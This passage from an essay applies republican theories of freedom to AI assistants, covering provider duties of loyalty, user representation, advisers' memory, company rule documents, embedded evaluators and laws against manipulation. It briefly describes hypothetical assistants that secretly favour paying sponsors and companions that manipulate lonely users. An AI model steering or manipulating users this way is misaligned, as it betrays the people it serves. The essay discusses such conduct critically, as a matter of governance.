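An appeal wouldn't help the gardener, because she doesn't know that anyone paid for her assistant to recommend a hedge trimmer. She would be better protected if the provider owed her a duty of loyalty like a lawyer's. A lawyer may not secretly take money from the other side, must keep a client's confidences, and may not abandon a client without taking reasonable steps to protect their interests. A provider with the same duties could not secretly sell its recommendations or sell her conversations to a third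 party.

Courts and professional bodies enforce a lawyer's duties, and the worst offenders lose the right to practise. Providers would need similar enforcement, with inspectors who could test assistants for bias, because customers seldom discover this sort of disloyalty themselves. The duty would also have to rule out deceiving people for their own good. Otherwise the company that tricked Lena into walking to work could claim it was being loyal to her by looking after her health. A provider could still set its prices and, after proper notice, stop offering the assistant.

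### A say for users as a group

These rights let users respond to a provider's decisions but not take part in making them. Maas argues that developers should "design for non-domination", which has two levels. In a particular project, the people a system will affect should help design it. At the level of institutions, the law must enable them to make developers take their interests into account. Otherwise their say depends on the developers' goodwill, because developers can consult them at length and then ignore them.

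Maas thinks this would not address the underlying problem, which is how freely companies can release new technology. Maas says it would be incorrect to speak of domination in medicine or the car industry, which are much more regulated. That goes too far, since a patient may still depend on the only company that makes a drug. But the comparison shows that a society can require companies to prove a product is safe before they sell it.

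AI companies have so far mostly offered consultation. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people around the world on how its models should behave, then changed some of its rules. The participants had no power to make OpenAI adopt anything. *Infrastructuring Contestability* (2025) proposes that communities should define and dispute the values that AI systems follow, within limits that have democratic legitimacy. It criticises approaches in which companies set the values, because these approaches offer no practical way to resolve conflicts between principles.

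Giving power to a community is a problem for members who disagree with it. The writer Jamie Susskind wants algorithms to meet moral standards that a community has chosen democratically, but Hamilton objects that such standards may themselves violate some people's republican freedom. The few ChatGPT users who still chose GPT-4o in January 2026 would probably have lost any vote on its future. Pettit requires that individuals have equal influence over decisions and be able to contest them, so users would need individual appeals as well as an elected panel.

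A union might do better than a panel for people like the gardener's brother, because the council already has to negotiate with it. Neither could make a company keep running an assistant at a loss.

### Advisers that know you well

A personalised adviser makes these problems harder, because it can use everything a person has told it. The philosopher Benjamin Lang (not the Benjamin Lange of the three principles) proposes "co-reasoning" as a safeguard in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025). The adviser and the user deliberate together, and the adviser points out where the user's conduct doesn't match the values they profess or hope to acquire. Lang thinks this participation can prevent the adviser from hijacking the user's values.

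Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, replies that this neglects politics. Queloz follows Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which holds that a society should prevent the worst abuses of power before it pursues the greatest good, and proposes three constraints. Preventing domination should take priority over helping people fulfil their aspirations. The public should be able to contest the norms advisers operate by. Designers should recognise that some civic burdens can't be personalised. For example, an adviser that treats every injustice as a personal challenge may teach an underpaid worker to budget when the worker needs a union.

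Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, accepts the priority of non-domination and supports public contestation, with some doubts about how much democratic control Queloz has in mind. But Lang rejects the constraint about civic burdens, arguing that an adviser that pushed political beliefs on someone would no longer be personalised. Republicans should have some sympathy with this, since pushing beliefs on people is a way of steering them. An adviser could still mention that unions exist and leave the worker to decide.

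Lang's main defence is that, once paired with a user, the adviser would take in information only from that user. Outsiders could then influence it only through the basic assumptions it needs to function, such as how to weigh evidence or how a person's values can change, and developers could disclose those. Lang regards making companies comply with this design as a separate matter. For a republican, compliance is most of the problem, because a company that can later redesign the adviser still has power over the people who trust it.

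Queloz and Lang also disagree about memory. Queloz imagines an adviser telling a user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, and suggests she may find this hard to resist. Lang answers that she ought to find it hard, just as she would if thirty friends and relatives told her the same thing, or if she reread her own journal. The comparison works only if the adviser's records are accurate. Nobody can easily corrupt thirty friends at once, and she keeps the journal herself. Letting her inspect and copy the adviser's records would largely answer Queloz's concern.

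### Rules that companies write for themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their assistants should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets businesses that build products on Claude restrict what it does, but not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should tell users when it can't help with something, so that they can look elsewhere. It should not manipulate them, or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above a business's instructions, and those above the user's. It also forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda.

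These rules give users some protection from the businesses between them and the AI companies, since those businesses cannot waive them, but how much depends on how reliably the models follow their training. They give much less protection from Anthropic and OpenAI, because each company can rewrite its own document and no user can take it to a tribunal for ignoring it. Even Lovett's standard requires a published rule to constrain the company effectively, and these mostly do not. A regulator might punish a company for deceiving customers if it secretly broke a published rule, but the company could avoid this by changing the rule first.

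Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. A model that reliably did this would be a limited check on the company, but the company trains the next model and could train it not to refuse.

Publishing the rules still has some value, since outsiders can compare an assistant's behaviour with them. In late 2026 both companies also let outsiders inspect their work from inside. Anthropic announced that October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

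Anthropic compared this arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to the industry, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Funding is another difficulty. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

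OpenAI's scheme is narrower. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had said he would grant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of that pledge, but is glad OpenAI is doing it when nobody was forcing it to. A republican would worry about the same fact, because it means the assessors' access depends on OpenAI's choice.

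If someone hostile bought either company, they might dismiss the assessors the same day. Gyges is therefore right that the assessors lack authority, but a flat no is slightly too strong. METR could tell the public that the new owner had dismissed it, and a company that values its reputation has some reason to avoid that.

The assessors mainly study dangerous behaviour and the company's safeguards against it, so the nearly blind man can't ask them to reopen his account. Transluce comes closest to ordinary users' concerns. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Users did not choose any of these assessors and can't tell them what to investigate.

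### What the law forbids

A company can't repeal a law against manipulation, and the EU has had one since February 2025. Its AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

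A user can complain to a national authority, and consumer organisations can bring collective actions. Both are a check on the worst manipulation, because the company does not control the people who enforce the law. But the gardener could hardly claim that an inferior hedge trimmer had done her significant harm. A lonely man whose AI companion pleads with him until three every morning has a better case, since the Act's preamble recognises that harm can accumulate over time. The provider keeps its power to influence people in ways that fall short of significant harm.

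Maas criticises another part of the Act, the technical standards that explain how companies can comply with many of its requirements. Private bodies write these standards, often with help from people employed by the industry, so the industry partly regulates itself. Maas thinks this leaves the industry's power insufficiently controlled, even on a view like Lovett's, and doubts that these people have the expertise to turn human rights into technical requirements. Maas adds that nothing forces them to serve the public's best interests, but acknowledges that on Lovett's view this last point arguably wouldn't matter.

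California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, covers a narrower set of products. A company must tell people that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. If it knows a user is a minor, it must take steps to keep the companion from producing sexually explicit images for them. By default, it must also remind these users at least every three hours to take a break and tell them again that the companion is not human.

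Under California's law, anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They can therefore enforce a rule without waiting for an official, which most users can't do. But the law doesn't require a company to give notice before changing a companion's personality, and it gives nobody a right to keep one. Luka could have made its changes to Replika without breaking this law.

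Hamilton argues that national regulation leaves multinational companies much room to act with impunity. Such regulation can also reach further than intended, as when Luka responded to an Italian order by changing its Replika app worldwide. An international rule might avoid both problems, but each user would have even less control over it.

### Protecting users from each other and from the state

Stronger rights for some users can weaken the protection of others. If every user had held a veto over changes, Character.AI could not have barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, because many of those under-18s would have objected. A panel elected by a companion app's most enthusiastic users might vote against safeguards that its most vulnerable users need. So a company should be able to make protective changes quickly, as long as someone outside the company can later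 decide whether they were protective.

The outside body is often a regulator, which gives officials power over assistants. A regulator that can order a company to make its assistant less manipulative might also be able to order it to say less about corruption in the government. The state would then have power over users, who could not leave it as they could leave a company. For this reason, Maas warns against giving governments too much power and suggests exploring an "associative democracy", which would leave much decision-making to citizens.

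Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, propose to restrain officials differently, by letting machines apply the rules. They start from Pettit's conditions for acceptable discretion. People must be able to contest an official's decisions and punish abuse, they must have good reason by local standards to trust the official, and they must have equal influence over laws that rest on reasons everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram think discretion can be objectionable even when these conditions are met. In their example, police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion". The standard is vague, so the authorities often defer to the officer's judgement, and a citizen in the street is at the officer's mercy however good the law is.

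People would not need to show deference to an automated system, and it would treat like cases alike. If it was transparent enough, they could also predict its decisions and plan accordingly. One objection is that the system would merely carry out the will of its designers. Sparks and Jayaram answer, with support from Lovett, that even then it is better to live under a general decision made in advance than under an official's choice in each case. They think the objection fails altogether if the people's representatives adopt the system, citizens can contest its decisions, and it considers only factors that everyone can accept. They admit that letting people appeal to a human brings back discretion, and suggest that this may be a reason to automate appeals too.

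The argument works well for some of the rules that users of assistants need. A computer can check whether a company gave thirty days' notice or exported a customer's data on time. A regulator could also publish a test in which a program asks an assistant a thousand shopping questions and checks whether it favours sponsors. Such a test would leave officials little room to punish a company for its politics.

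A simple, strict program works badly for hard cases. It could refuse the nearly blind man more time to find another assistant because his form was a day late, when a person might have made an exception. Nor can it decide whether a companion's plea to stay is manipulative, when philosophers can't agree on what manipulation is. A language model could give an answer, but its developer would then influence how the state applied the law. The government might even have to buy the model from one of the companies it was regulating.
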